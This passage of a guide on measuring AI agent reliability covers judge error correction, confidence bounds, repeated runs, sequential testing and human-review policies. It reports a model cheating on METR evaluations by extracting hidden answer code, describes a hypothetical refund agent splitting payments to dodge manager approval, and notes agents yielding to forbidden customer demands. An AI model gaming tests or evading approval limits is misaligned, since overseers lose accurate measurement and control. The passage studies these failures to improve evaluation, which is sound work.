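An agent may also get the required result by cheating. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

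The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, depended heavily on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The agent did the same things in all three cases. Leaving out the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

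A refund agent could cheat by splitting a $300 refund into three payments of $100 to stay under the limit for manager approval. The customer would receive the right amount, but the retailer should count the run as a failure, because the limit exists so that a manager reviews large refunds. The retailer should decide this before the test, when it doesn't yet know which choice would make the agent look better. It should also tell the agent about the limit, since METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

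### What run logs add to scores

The three payments add up to the correct $300, so only the log, the full record of the run, shows that the agent avoided the limit. Deployers can also use logs to find out why runs failed. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. If a badly described payment tool causes most of the refund agent's failures, the retailer can fix the tool and keep the agent.

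Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tau-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, and used an AI judge to find runs where the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question and reading some logs by hand to write a rubric. If an AI model then applies the rubric, people should check its labels on logs that weren't used to write it. The next step is to compare the labels with the runs' outcomes. If nearly all the split refunds occurred in failed runs, for example, they can't have inflated the success rate by much.

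The logs also have to be complete. In one of Im's experiments, an AI model had to approve each change before it took effect, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times. A judge given logs cut off in the same way would make similar mistakes.

Using AI models to read logs could bring back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task. This is plausible, but the judges in Im's study missed forbidden changes even with the complete record. Those judges had to decide whether the whole run succeeded, so a narrower question, such as "Did the agent split a refund?", might work better. The retailer would need to test this on labelled logs.

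### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the retailer knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the success rate that the judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The runs that a judge passes consist of good runs that it passes correctly and bad runs that it fails to catch:

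share passed = true rate × share of good runs passed + (1 − true rate) × (1 − share of bad runs caught)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share passed + share of bad runs caught − 1) / (share of good runs passed + share of bad runs caught − 1)

Suppose employees label 350 randomly chosen runs and find 300 good and 50 bad. The judge passes 294 of the good runs (0.98) and catches 30 of the bad ones (0.60). It then grades another 2,000 runs and passes 1,800 (0.90). The estimated true success rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or 86.2%. With 10,000 requests a month, the retailer should expect about 1,380 failures, instead of the 1,000 it would calculate from the judge's pass rate.

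Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. If the runs are independent, the interval here is about 81% to 91%. Treating the judge as perfect would give 88.7% to 91.3%, which is far too narrow and excludes the corrected estimate.

The 350 human labels alone give a success rate of 85.7%, with an interval of about 82% to 89%. This is narrower than the corrected interval, so grading another 2,000 runs with this judge gave a less precise estimate than using only the labels the retailer already had. A judge that caught 48 of the 50 bad runs would reduce the margin of error from nearly 5 points to about 2.5, compared with 3.7 for the human labels alone.

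Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later test could save the retailer labour, but it is risky because the judge's quality can differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions. With the same judge, the denominator in the correction, which measures the judge's quality, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In that subject, using one set of error rates for both models could lead a tester to conclude with confidence that the better model was worse.

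Suppose the retailer switches to an agent that also succeeds 86.2% of the time but explains its mistakes more convincingly, so that the judge catches only 40% of them. If the retailer still used the judge's old error rates, the corrected estimate would be about 91%, and the new agent would look better than the old one. The same problem can arise between kinds of request, because a judge may catch a wrong delivery date more often than a refund to an impostor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study that applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items, acknowledges a similar limitation, since it had to assume that the judge's error rates were constant across all the pairs.

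A small denominator also magnifies chance errors. With the retailer's judge, an error of one point in the share of runs it passes moves the estimate by 1.7 points. If the judge caught only 10% of bad runs, the same error would move the estimate by 12.5 points. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled success rate and adjusts it using the judge's results on the larger set. PPI++ needs fresh human labels for each agent.

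### A test with a controlled error rate

A deployer often needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an agent fails less than 20% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into such a test. The test assumes that the agent fails too often unless the evidence shows otherwise, and it limits the probability of approving an agent that does fail too often, for example to 5%.

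The test first converts the maximum failure rate into the share of runs that the judge should flag as failures. If exactly 20% of runs fail, the retailer's judge should flag 60% of those and 2% of the rest, or 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 13.6% of all runs. The test then subtracts a margin for chance:

highest share flagged = s − 1.645 × √[s(1 − s)/n + a²t(1 − t)/b + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/g]

Here a is the maximum failure rate (0.20), s is the share of runs the judge is expected to flag (0.136), and n is the number of runs that only the judge graded (2,000). The judge flags a share t of bad runs (0.60) and a share f of good ones (0.02), measured on b labelled bad runs (50) and g labelled good runs (300). The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly approving the agent.

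The margin is 2.8 points, so the judge may flag at most 10.8% of runs. It flagged 10%, so the agent passes. With a maximum failure rate of 15%, the limit would be 8.4% and the agent would fail, even though its estimated failure rate is 13.8%. Without the margin, that limit would be 10.7% and the retailer would approve the agent on weak evidence.

The formula can make the retailer overconfident when it has few labels. If the judge flagged none of the labelled good runs, the formula's term for wrongly flagging good runs would be zero, as if the retailer knew for certain that the judge never makes that error. Feng and colleagues also found that their test needs a good enough judge to beat one that uses only the human labels. All the practical methods they compared did worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

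### Letting a judge replace people

Another approach is to let the judge decide only the runs on which its verdict is most dependable. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the grading a judge can take over this way in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*. Their judge scores each run from 0 to 1. Runs below one threshold fail automatically, runs above another pass automatically, and people grade the rest. The researchers set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the share of automatic decisions that are wrong stays within a chosen limit.

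With a budget of 10%, a small judge trained for the purpose could take over about 30% of the grading on tau2-bench conversations and 59% on web tasks. The best large commercial model could grade 70% of the web tasks, at roughly 100 times the small judge's cost per decision, but none of the tau2-bench conversations. Four of the six configurations tested could not take over any grading on either.

Nearly all of this saving came from failing bad runs automatically, because the judges could seldom pass runs with enough certainty. There were many bad runs to fail, since agents succeeded between 16% and 48% of the time in the seven collections of runs that Gan and colleagues studied. The retailer's agent fails in only about 14% of runs, so even a perfect judge could save little work by rejecting failures. Any large saving would have to come from passing good runs automatically. A 10% error budget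 would be far too loose for that, since passing every run unread would be wrong only about 14% of the time.

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and ignoring this can make a judge look safer than it is. In one collection, the standard calculation would have let the judge decide 98% of runs with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, errors exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Their own method resamples whole tasks when it sets the thresholds, and it passed all their checks on new tasks. No threshold helps if the log doesn't show whether the run succeeded. For example, a judge can't tell from a conversation whether a payment reached the right account.

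### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people who know the policy may still disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure has already resolved their disagreements. In Im's study, the two annotators initially agreed in 84.2% of runs on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65.0% on whether it had followed the policy. They then agreed on a clearer criterion for policy compliance and relabelled the runs. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often.

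If the retailer's employees disagree about whether a run succeeded, the retailer should first find out why. One employee may have missed a message, in which case a second look resolves the disagreement. The policy may also be unclear, for example about whether a torn box counts as damage. Unlike a benchmark's users, the retailer wrote the policy and can change it. It can also replace a broad question, such as "Did the agent follow the policy?", with narrower ones that people are less likely to disagree about, such as "Did it verify the customer before paying?"

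Some disagreements will remain, because reasonable employees can draw different conclusions from the same blurred photograph. Two employees should then label the runs separately, keep their original labels and record the reason for any final decision. The retailer can calculate the success rate twice, counting the runs they disagree on first as failures and then as successes. If both employees pass 70 of 100 disputed refunds, both fail 18 and they differ on 12, the rate is between 70% and 82%. The agent would meet a 65% requirement and miss a 90% requirement however those 12 are decided. With a 75% requirement, the result depends on the 12, and more runs of the agent would not settle it.

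The retailer can also compare the agent with its own staff. If two employees agree on 88% of disputed refunds, it would be unreasonable to require the agent to agree with one of them 95% of the time. But an agent that agrees with employees as often as they agree with each other may still make worse mistakes. For example, the employees may disagree only when a photograph is blurred, while the agent disagrees with both of them because it gives refunds to impostors.

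## How many runs support a claim

Even with a faultless grader, a good test result may be partly luck. Suppose the retailer's agent handles all 59 requests in a test correctly. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would do this 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 90% would also do it in about one of every 500 such tests. More runs let the retailer rule out more of the lower rates.

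### The confidence bound

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is p^n. For p = 0.95, the chance of 59 straight successes is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and a less reliable agent has a smaller chance. A retailer that requires 59 straight successes before claiming a success rate of at least 95% therefore has less than a 5% chance of approving an agent whose true rate is lower. In statistical terms, 95% is the lower confidence bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence. The two percentages need not match, because the first is the claimed success rate and the second reflects how rarely the method leads to a false claim.

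The number of clean runs for any claim is:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(claimed success rate), rounded up

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a deployer needs 59 runs with no failures. A 99% success rate requires 299 such runs, and 99.9% requires 2,995. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate gives roughly the same number, so a failure rate of 1% requires about 300 runs. The table shows how many more runs are needed if some fail.

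| Claimed success rate | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 10,511 |

These figures come from an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value q at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

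sum over j from 0 to k of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j) = 0.05

In a spreadsheet, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives q. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. The paper avoids the more familiar formulas that assume a normal distribution, because those are unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero.

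If the vendor's 94% comes from 50 runs, it supports only a claim of at least 85%, while 5,000 runs would support a claim of at least 93.4%. In the retailer's own test, the agent handled 78 of 80 order-status requests correctly. That is 97.5%, but it supports only a claim of at least 92.3%. Even if the agent had stopped all 40 impostors, the retailer could claim only that the agent pays fewer than 7.2% of impostors.

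To find the standard error of the weighted success rate, the retailer can calculate share² × success rate × failure rate / number of cases for each kind of request, add the results, and take the square root. This gives 1.25 percentage points. The lower bound is about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, so the weighted success rate of 92.5% supports a claim of about 90%.

The method assumes that the grader never passes a bad run. If the grader catches only 60% of bad runs, as the AI judge in the earlier example did, a claim of 99% reliability takes 498 clean verdicts instead of 299.

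### Agents close to the threshold

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. With 124 runs and two failures allowed, the same agent would pass 87% of the time, and the retailer's risk of approving an agent with a true success rate below 95% would still be under 5%.

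The closer an agent's true rate is to the threshold, the more runs it takes to tell the two apart. If q₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and q₁ the agent's true one, the number of runs that gives the agent an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

n ≈ [1.645 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₀ − q₁)²

| True success rate | Runs to show at least 95% |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 120 |
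| 98% | about 250 |
| 97% | about 630 |
| 96% | about 2,700 |
| 95.5% | about 11,400 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If the retailer's agent really succeeds 95.5% of the time, improving it may well take less effort than proving that it meets a 95% requirement.

GS and colleagues ran into this problem when testing controllers for a simulated car, which were allowed to fail in at most 5% of runs. One controller failed in 4.31% of 10,000 runs and passed. Under slightly different conditions, the same controller failed 4.59% of the time and did not pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.12%. With a single test at 95% confidence, the bound would have been 4.95% and the controller would have passed. GS and colleagues required more confidence from each test because they tested the controller under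 12 sets of conditions, and each test is another chance for an unreliable controller to pass by luck. Dividing the permitted risk of a wrong approval by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total risk within the limit. If the retailer wants to be 95% confident about all six kinds of request at once, it needs 477 clean runs of each kind to claim 99% reliability, instead of 299.

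### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The counts above require independent runs, and five runs of the same refund request are not independent. If an awkward feature of the request makes the agent fail once, the agent will probably fail all five times.

Researchers measure this with the correlation within tasks, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from differences between runs of the same task. If a tester runs N tasks R times each, the results are worth:

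N × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ) independent runs

With 100 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the 500 runs are equivalent to 500 / 3.4, or about 147, independent runs. They would be equivalent to only 100 for Agent A from the earlier example, which always solves the same nine tasks in ten and so has a correlation of 1, and to the full 500 for Agent B, which solves every task 90% of the time and has a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 0.6, repeating the same 100 tasks can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 / 0.6, or about 167, independent runs.

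A correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 when agents ran up to 64 times on each question from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models wrote programs for 99 problems, five times each. The median correlation was 0.74, and on about 80% of problems the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. Compared with one run per problem, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct margin by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The models wrote each program in a single reply, so agents that work over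 many steps may vary more.

Ignoring the correlation is especially risky when no run fails. A retailer that runs 60 requests five times each without a failure has only 60 independent results if each request always has the same outcome. Those results are enough to claim 95% reliability, but the retailer might claim 99% because it counted 300 runs and the test for 99% requires 299.

Different tasks can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Messages from the same customer or test cases written from one template form similar clusters, so the retailer should count the clusters as well as the cases.

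### When to add tasks and when to add runs

The variance of a measured success rate has two parts:

variance = variance between tasks / N + variance within tasks / (N × R)

Adding tasks reduces the error from variance both between tasks and within them, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from variance within them. If the total number of runs is fixed, the tester should therefore use as many different tasks as possible. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks run 40 times each.

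New tasks cost money too, because somebody has to write the answer key. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the most economical number of runs per task as:

R = √[(variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

If the correlation is 0.6, the first ratio is 0.4 / 0.6. Suppose the retailer spends $20 preparing each request and $1 on each run, including grading. The formula then gives about 3.7, so the retailer should run each request four times. If preparing a request cost only $1, one run per request would be best.

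The retailer also needs repeated runs to measure pass^5, and two or three runs of some tasks to estimate the correlation. It should test at the temperature the agent will use in service, rather than lower the temperature to save runs. Miller warns that lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between tasks.

### Choosing between two agents

A buyer often cares more about which of two agents is better than about either agent's exact success rate. If both agents attempt the same cases, the retailer should compare them case by case, as Miller recommends. Suppose one succeeds on 360 of 400 requests and the other on 372. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.9, so the difference could be due to chance. If the agents' results differ on only 28 requests, with the second succeeding on 20 and the first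 on eight, the case-by-case comparison reduces the margin to 2.6 points, and the second agent's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Small differences take many runs to establish. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify which of several recovery actions, such as retrying or checking the result, works best after an agent fails. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, their method certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When the lead was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. Their formula is cautious because it allows for the worst possible variation in results. With three actions and a 5% error rate, it needs about 2,660 runs per action to certify a measured lead of 6 points. The study compared actions with each other rather than an agent with a required success rate,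 but both calculations depend on the square of the gap.

Some comparisons need only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmark results to see how soon a tester could have stopped and still reached the same verdict on which of two agents was better. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it produced at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction, covered the different task groups and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided.

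| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | More than 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, running a quarter of the tasks avoided most wrong verdicts but left 56% of comparisons undecided. Running 35% was enough if the tester only wanted to know whether one agent led by more than 10 points. On tau-bench, running the cheapest tasks first saved money but missed some kinds of work, and it led to rejecting the better agent in both comparisons where the lead exceeded 10 points. The tau-bench results cover only four agents. The results from both benchmarks assume that the full benchmark's verdict is correct, so they can't show how many of its own requests the retailer needs to test to predict future results.

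### Reporting the best of several attempts

If the retailer tries several versions of the agent's instructions and reports the highest score, it overstates the agent's quality, just as a vendor does by publishing its best result. Suppose the retailer tests ten versions, all with a true success rate of 90%, on the same 100 requests. Luck moves each score by about 3 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will be about 94% on average. The overstatement would be somewhat smaller in practice, because all the versions tend to fail on the same hard requests.

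The error also affects confidence bounds. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-run test. If ten such versions take the test independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes.

The retailer can avoid the error by reporting the chosen version's score on the 400 requests it set aside. If that score is lower, the first score was probably inflated, and the agent has not become worse. If the retailer knows beforehand that it will try ten versions, it can instead divide the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion by ten, which raises the required number of clean runs from 59 to 104. That correction fails if employees keep creating new versions after seeing the results and nobody counts them.

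Rerunning the winning version on the same requests removes the luck of the first runs, but the requests themselves may still happen to suit that version. Even a choice that comes out the same each time may be a poor one. In one of the experiments by Xu and colleagues, two separate sets of runs agreed on the best recovery actions 85.4% of the time, yet the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new runs. The two sets agreed because the actions had usually all failed and therefore tied.

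### Stopping early

Deciding when to stop a test by looking at the results raises the chance of wrongly approving an agent. Suppose the retailer plans 59 runs and will accept the agent if none fail, but one does. It looks at the table, continues to 93 runs and accepts the agent if there is still only one failure. If there are two, it continues to 124 runs and accepts the agent if there are still only two. Each test alone would approve an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% less than 5% of the time, but together they would approve it about 9% of the time.

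Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a remedy called a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each run. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any time. Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing the most informative question to ask next, but on some datasets picking questions at random did better.

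The freedom to stop at any time can be expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that stops once the observed failure rate plus a margin is within the limit. With d as the permitted error, the margin after n runs is:

√[ln(2 × log₂(2n) / d) / (2n)]

At 95% confidence, an agent with no failures would need 1,222 runs to meet a 5% limit on its failure rate, compared with 59 in a fixed-length test. The margin is the same for an agent that fails 1% of the time as for one that fails half the time, although the first agent's results vary much less.

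The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs fewer runs because it compares just two success rates. Suppose the retailer considers 95% too low and 99% good. The retailer starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. It approves the agent if the score reaches 18 and rejects it if the score falls to 0.105. An agent that never fails passes after 71 runs, and each failure requires another 39 successes to offset it.

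With these limits, the retailer would wrongly approve a 95% agent about 5% of the time and correctly approve a 99% agent about 94% of the time. A fixed test with similar error rates takes 153 runs and allows three failures. The sequential test takes about 105 runs on average for the 99% agent and about 60 for the 95% agent. It takes longer for agents between the two rates.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this test to check whether an agent has become worse after a change, with a verdict of pass, fail or "inconclusive". Detecting a 10-point drop with a fixed test takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios could cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, but also wrote the software being tested. The study's 7,605 runs cost only $227, or about three cents each, so they were probably much simpler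 than the runs behind the $5 to $15 estimate.

### Certificates from a few human checks

Conformal prediction gives guarantees about future cases without assuming how errors are distributed. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses it to certify a system with only 50 to 100 human checks. The tester asks each question several times, perhaps ten, and groups matching answers. A person then checks whether the most common answer is right. The "reliability level" is the number of questions on which it was right, divided by the number of questions plus one. If 96 of 100 were right, the level would be 96/101, or 95.0%. Repeating each question only until the ranking of answers was clear reduced the cost of using the model by about half.

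This level is less cautious than a confidence bound. Its guarantee holds on average over all the samples of questions the tester might have drawn, but the one actually drawn may have been lucky. For the same 96 successes in 100, the exact method gives a lower bound of 91.1% at 95% confidence. With 59 right answers out of 59, the reliability level is 98.3%, but the retailer can claim only 95% at 95% confidence.

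The certificate also applies to the most common of several answers, not to a single run. The retailer could ask an agent ten times whether a claim deserves a refund and follow the most common answer, but it would have to do the same for live requests too. Mouzouni tested the method on single questions with short answers, and grouping ten long conversations by meaning would be much harder.

### Failures too rare to test for

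Suppose the retailer wants to show that its agent causes a serious harm, such as exposing a customer's bank details, less than once in 2,000 requests. It needs about 5,990 clean runs at 95% confidence. This is possible, though checking them by hand would take about 500 hours at five minutes per run. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 requests, it needs about 300,000 clean runs, or 30 months of its normal traffic. The vendor would almost certainly update the agent before then, and clean runs of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

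Engineers knew before there were AI agents that very low failure rates can take too long to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

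Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a clean record is weak evidence about a much longer future period. If a tester knows nothing else about a system that has run for some time without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. By the same reasoning, after 5,990 clean runs the retailer would have about a 37% chance of getting through the next 10,000 requests, one month's work, without this harm.

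This limits what a deployer can claim from testing alone, but it doesn't show that an agent is unsafe. The limit matters most when a single failure would be intolerable. If a mistake costs $400 and happens once in 2,000 requests, the retailer loses about $2,000 a month and may accept that, but it can't treat the exposure of bank details the same way.

### Prior evidence, targeted tests and redundancy

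Deployers often know something about an agent before they test it, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that knowledge. The tester assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, then revises them as results come in. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean runs the probability that the rate is below q is 1 − (1 − q)^(n + 1). On that assumption, the retailer would need 5,989 clean runs instead of 5,990, so the method saves almost no testing unless the tester has real evidence to put into it.

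Suppose the vendor can show 20,000 clean runs for other customers. If the retailer counts each as a tenth of a run of its own, it needs 3,989 more of its own, but if it counts each as three tenths, it needs none. The answer depends almost entirely on a weight that nobody has measured, and results can vary widely between companies. Littlewood and Strigini similarly objected that prior evidence strong enough to support a claim of extreme reliability would be very hard to obtain.

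Targeted tests can reduce the number of runs far more if the retailer knows what triggers the harm. Suppose the agent might pay impostors, who send 0.2% of requests. To keep such payments below one in 2,000 requests, the agent must pay fewer than a quarter of impostors, and 11 clean runs with impostors are enough to show this. Even a limit of one in 100,000 requests takes only 598 clean runs with impostors, instead of about 300,000 with ordinary requests. These figures hold only if the test impostors are as cunning as real ones and the 0.2% stays accurate even if a trick that works attracts more fraudsters. The retailer can't use this method for a trigger that nobody has thought of, such as an unusual combination of database errors, because it has no test cases and doesn't know how often the trigger occurs.

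Redundancy means adding a second safeguard to catch what the first misses. If the agent lets through one bad payment in 50 and a separate check misses one in 50, only one in 2,500 would get past both, provided their errors are independent. The retailer could test each with 149 clean runs on payments that should be stopped, while testing the pair directly would take about 7,500.

But the errors may not be independent, as the experiments with agents built on the same model showed. Butler and Finelli discussed similar results for programs written by separate teams. If the check misses half of the bad payments that the agent lets through, because both accept the same forged documents, one in 100 gets past both, 25 times the calculated rate. Measuring how often both fail takes roughly as many runs as testing the pair directly.

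Safeguards that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different cases. A payment system that refuses any refund above the price paid doesn't use the customer's message, so a persuasive story can't affect it. The retailer can also inspect and test that rule as an ordinary program. But the rule would still let an impostor collect a refund of the price paid.

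## Human review, restricted permissions and limited release

A payment rule like this is part of the system the retailer will run, as are the employees who take over difficult cases. An agent that gets 40% of disputed refunds wrong does little harm if employees decide all the disputes. The retailer therefore has to evaluate the agent together with its reviewers and limits, because customers will deal only with the combination.

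### Reliability with review

An oversight policy says which of an agent's actions or results a person reviews, approves or takes over. In the simplest kind, the agent's result stands in some cases and an employee decides the others. The reliability of the whole system is then:

system reliability = share accepted × success rate on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Take the vendor's breakdown from earlier, in which the agent succeeds on 98% of simple requests, 90% of ordinary refunds and 60% of disputes. With the retailer's mix of requests, that comes to 88.7% overall. Now suppose the retailer sends all disputes, 15% of its requests, to employees who are right 92% of the time. On the other 85%, the agent succeeds 93.8% of the time, so the system's reliability is:

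0.85 × 0.938 + 0.15 × 0.92 ≈ 0.935

Failures fall from 1,130 to 650 a month, but this requires employees to decide 1,500 disputes a month, which takes 125 hours at five minutes each.

Even if employees decided every dispute correctly, the figure would rise only to 94.7%, because most of the remaining failures are ordinary refunds that nobody reviews. Suppose the retailer needs 95%, and its employees get 97% of ordinary refunds right. If it picked refunds for review at random, employees would have to check another 2,140 a month. If it could pick out a group in which the agent fails 30% of the time, 560 would be enough. The number of extra reviews needed therefore depends heavily on how well the retailer can tell which refunds the agent is likely to get wrong.

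Review also helps only where the reviewers are more accurate than the agent. If employees got 97% of order-status questions right, having them redo the agent's answers would make the service slightly worse.

### READY, step by step

*READY or Not*, the September 2026 study from Scale AI, turns this formula into a procedure called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It has four steps:

1. Define success for the work in question, including any steps the agent must follow.
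2. Run the agent on representative cases and divide them into a development set and a held-out set. On the development set, find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the required reliability.
3. Freeze that policy.
4. Apply it to the held-out cases and calculate a lower confidence bound on the system's reliability. The policy qualifies only if the bound reaches the target.

The researchers tried this on clinical audits. In each case, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no, or "indeterminate" if data were missing or the medical evidence was ambiguous. A run succeeded if the agent's answer matched the reference answer. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases, split at random into two halves of 375.

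The oversight policy used the confidence the agent stated in its report. The system accepted the agent's verdict if that confidence was above a threshold, and a clinician would decide if it was below. Since the clinician steps in only after the agent has finished, the researchers could try every threshold on the saved runs without rerunning the agents. The study didn't employ any clinicians for this step and assumed that reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received.

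The two systems mentioned earlier with nearly equal accuracy were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how much review each needed to meet a 76% target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review (development cases) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of held-out cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
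| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the policy still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

With Sonnet 5, the policy accepted 264 of the 375 held-out verdicts. About 84% of these were right, which gives a lower bound of 79.5% on their accuracy. The lower bound for the whole system is therefore 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 82.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence predicted its mistakes better, with a discrimination score of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

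Both systems ended up well above 76% because the researchers added a safety margin, choosing the threshold that reached the target plus five percentage points on the development cases. Across all 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the policies chosen this way qualified on the held-out cases, compared with only 46% without the margin. A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases will often fall a little short on the next. A policy also has to score above the target to qualify, because its lower confidence bound must itself reach the target.

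GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. With a larger margin it would have qualified, but 32% of cases would have gone to review. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only because its policy sent every case to a clinician, leaving the agent with no decisions to make. The 95% includes policies like this, so a deployer should always check the share of cases sent to review alongside the verdict.

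### How far to trust the READY results

The amount of review each system needs depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. If they were right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would need review in 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 41.6%. With perfect reviewers, the shares would be nearly the same, at 27.2% and 25.6%. The assumption also applies the same accuracy to every case, although a policy that works as intended sends reviewers the hardest ones.

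*READY or Not* deals with this partly by reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. The retailer can do the same calculation:

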